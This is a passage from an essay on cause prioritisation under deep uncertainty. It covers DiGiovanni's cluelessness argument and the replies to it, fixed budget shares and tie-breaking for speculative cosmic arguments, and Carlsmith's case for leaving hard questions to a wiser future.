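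*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) replaces a single expected value with a range that covers every plausible way of filling in the missing details. In the worked example, suppose that any chance from 40% to 60% of having the direction right is equally defensible. The speculative project is then worth anything from −2 to 2, and the evidence doesn't favor any number in that range. The ordinary project is worth 1, so we can't say which is better, and making the ordinary project slightly more valuable wouldn't change that.

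This doesn't count against cosmic arguments specifically, because the ordinary project also has distant effects. DiGiovanni's conclusion would remove both the 5,000-to-1 ratio and any impartial reason for the foundation to prefer AI safety to pandemic prevention. His evidence includes the history of effective altruism, in which people have repeatedly discovered considerations that changed their assessment of a project from good to bad.

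### Replies to DiGiovanni

MacAskill and Soares have both suggested that unknown consequences should cancel out, because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that whenever we discover a new consideration, it changes what we should expect of the rest, so they no longer cancel out. That answer is incomplete, since seeing a coin land also changes the odds, yet even odds were correct before the toss. His better point is that we already have reasons on both sides that don't look equally strong, so treating them as equal would be arbitrary.

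Gregory Lewis argues that the speculative project would have positive value even if our judgments were only slightly better than chance, such as right 51% of the time. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of even this much skill. Forecasters have shown skill on near-term questions, but he doubts that it carries over to superintelligence, space colonization or dealings with other universes.

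Others reject the conclusion because they find it less plausible than the claim that some acts are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni thinks we can see directly that cruelty is wrong in some sense, but can't see the sum of an act's effects across the cosmos. This is persuasive about cosmic sums, but it doesn't help anyone who thought those sums were the reason to avoid cruelty.

The hardest objection for DiGiovanni concerns where cluelessness begins. Richard Ngo points out that we also lack precise models in everyday decisions and never think of everything, yet we aren't clueless about them. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work, argues that he doesn't make clear where cluelessness begins, and that an impartial choice would be justified in at least some contrived cases. DiGiovanni does propose that we are clueless about which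 of two acts is better when the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test seems right, but it has to be applied case by case, so it is hard to establish that we are clueless about *every* pair of acts.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry, proposes starting from the reasons for and against particular acts rather than from an estimate of total welfare. That would make a choice possible, but someone would still have to explain why the reasons we happen to know about should settle what is best for everyone.

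What a person should do depends on where she thinks the argument goes wrong. If she may set aside consequences she is clueless about, DiGiovanni thinks she should arguably favor near-term causes. If she should always act on her best guess, she has to include as many strange considerations as she can, so it would be inconsistent to trust best guesses about the far future but refuse to make them about aliens. If some cautious steps avoid the problem, such as saving money until the evidence improves, she should take those.

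### Ignoring the arguments, or giving them a share

The simplest policy is to leave cosmic arguments out, as Bostrom did in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. That makes a model manageable, but its advice holds only if the omitted arguments wouldn't change it.

A general policy of ignoring strange arguments also needs a rule for deciding which arguments are strange. Carlsmith points out that much of today's common sense would have seemed bizarre to people in other times and places. Ajeya Cotra compared following strange arguments to riding a train to crazy town. There is no special reason to think longtermism is the last reasonable stop. Cotra said that seeing the later stops made her less willing to commit fully to longtermism and more sympathetic to people who had got off before it.

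Giving speculative projects a fixed share of effort is a compromise. Suppose each unit a donor spends on ordinary projects does 1 unit of good. A unit spent on speculative projects does 10 units of good if she is right about the direction of a cosmic argument, and 10 units of harm if she is wrong. She thinks she has a 60% chance of being right, so she expects 2 units of good per unit spent. If the true chance is 40%, the expected result is 2 units of harm.

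| Policy | Expected value if 60% is right | Expected value if 40% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the argument | 100 | 100 |
| Give it a tenth of the budget | 110 | 70 |
| Give it the whole budget | 200 | −200 |

Giving each speculative argument a fixed share of the budget limits the damage from a mistake, and no mugger can raise that share by promising more. But the size of the share and the way of counting arguments are both arbitrary. Twenty arguments with 5% each would use up the whole budget, but if they were grouped under one heading, they would get 5% in total.

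Funders have divided money this way between broad outlooks. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, which Carlsmith describes as one of the two largest funders of effective altruist work, expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for longtermist causes. That share covered longtermism as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how much the funder would have given to cosmic arguments.

### Using the arguments to break ties

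A more cautious donor could consult cosmic arguments only when ordinary reasons leave two options equal. Since exact ties are rare, this is almost the same as ignoring them. If she also consults them for near-ties, small losses in ordinary value can add up. If she loses 5% of the remaining value at each of twenty successive steps, she ends up with about 36% of the original.

A related approach is to act on a cosmic argument only where ordinary reasons support the same action. Carlsmith says many longtermists already do something like this. They work to prevent engineered pandemics, wars between great powers and AI disasters, which are worth preventing for the sake of people alive today, and they don't demand extreme sacrifices for the future. He would be especially cautious about acting on arguments that still feel clever and brittle rather than directly plausible.

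Research groups have made similar choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't currently treat ECL as a priority, but it studies how AI systems can avoid destructive bargaining, which would be useful on Earth even if nobody ever encountered aliens. This approach risks missing any action that only a cosmic argument supports. If simulators would shut us down for running ancestor simulations, for example, we might not recognize the danger in time from ordinary reasons alone.

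### Leaving the questions to a wiser future

Carlsmith prefers to study strange arguments seriously, act on them cautiously, and help humanity reach a future with far more wisdom and power to deal with them. He calls this "wisdom longtermism", in contrast to "welfare longtermism", which values the future mainly for the well-being of the people in it.

People who value different things about the future can favor different gambles. Suppose humanity could have one galaxy for certain or a 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies. The gamble yields 100 galaxies in expectation, so someone who values welfare in proportion to resources should take it. Someone who mainly wants a wise civilization to exist might refuse, because one galaxy may be enough for that civilization to work out what matters.

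Carlsmith admits that nobody has a rigorous argument for favoring the policy of trying to reach a wiser future over every rival. Someone concerned with infinite payoffs could instead try to convert as many people as possible to the religion that promises the largest heaven. Carlsmith thinks that trying to reach a wiser future is more robust to our present ignorance, but he also notes that it looks good on ordinary grounds, perhaps suspiciously so.

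Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to later generations. The team funded through Manifund turned to studying how well AI models reason about philosophy, which could help with many arguments.

Waiting can fail because the wiser people we leave these questions to may never exist, for example if we live in a short simulation or if almost all civilizations at our stage die out. Some opportunities may also expire. Nguyen and Aldred fear that the opportunity for ECL will be lost if early AI systems settle on a decision theory that excludes it. DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell whether trying to build wisdom or save resources does more good than harm overall, since saved money might have paid for an opportunity that won't come again.

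People who want their successors to decide have to keep those successors alive and able to change course, which means avoiding irreversible commitments. They also have to watch for the few questions that can't wait, and Carlsmith warns that words like "caution" and "wisdom" can make these easy to overlook.
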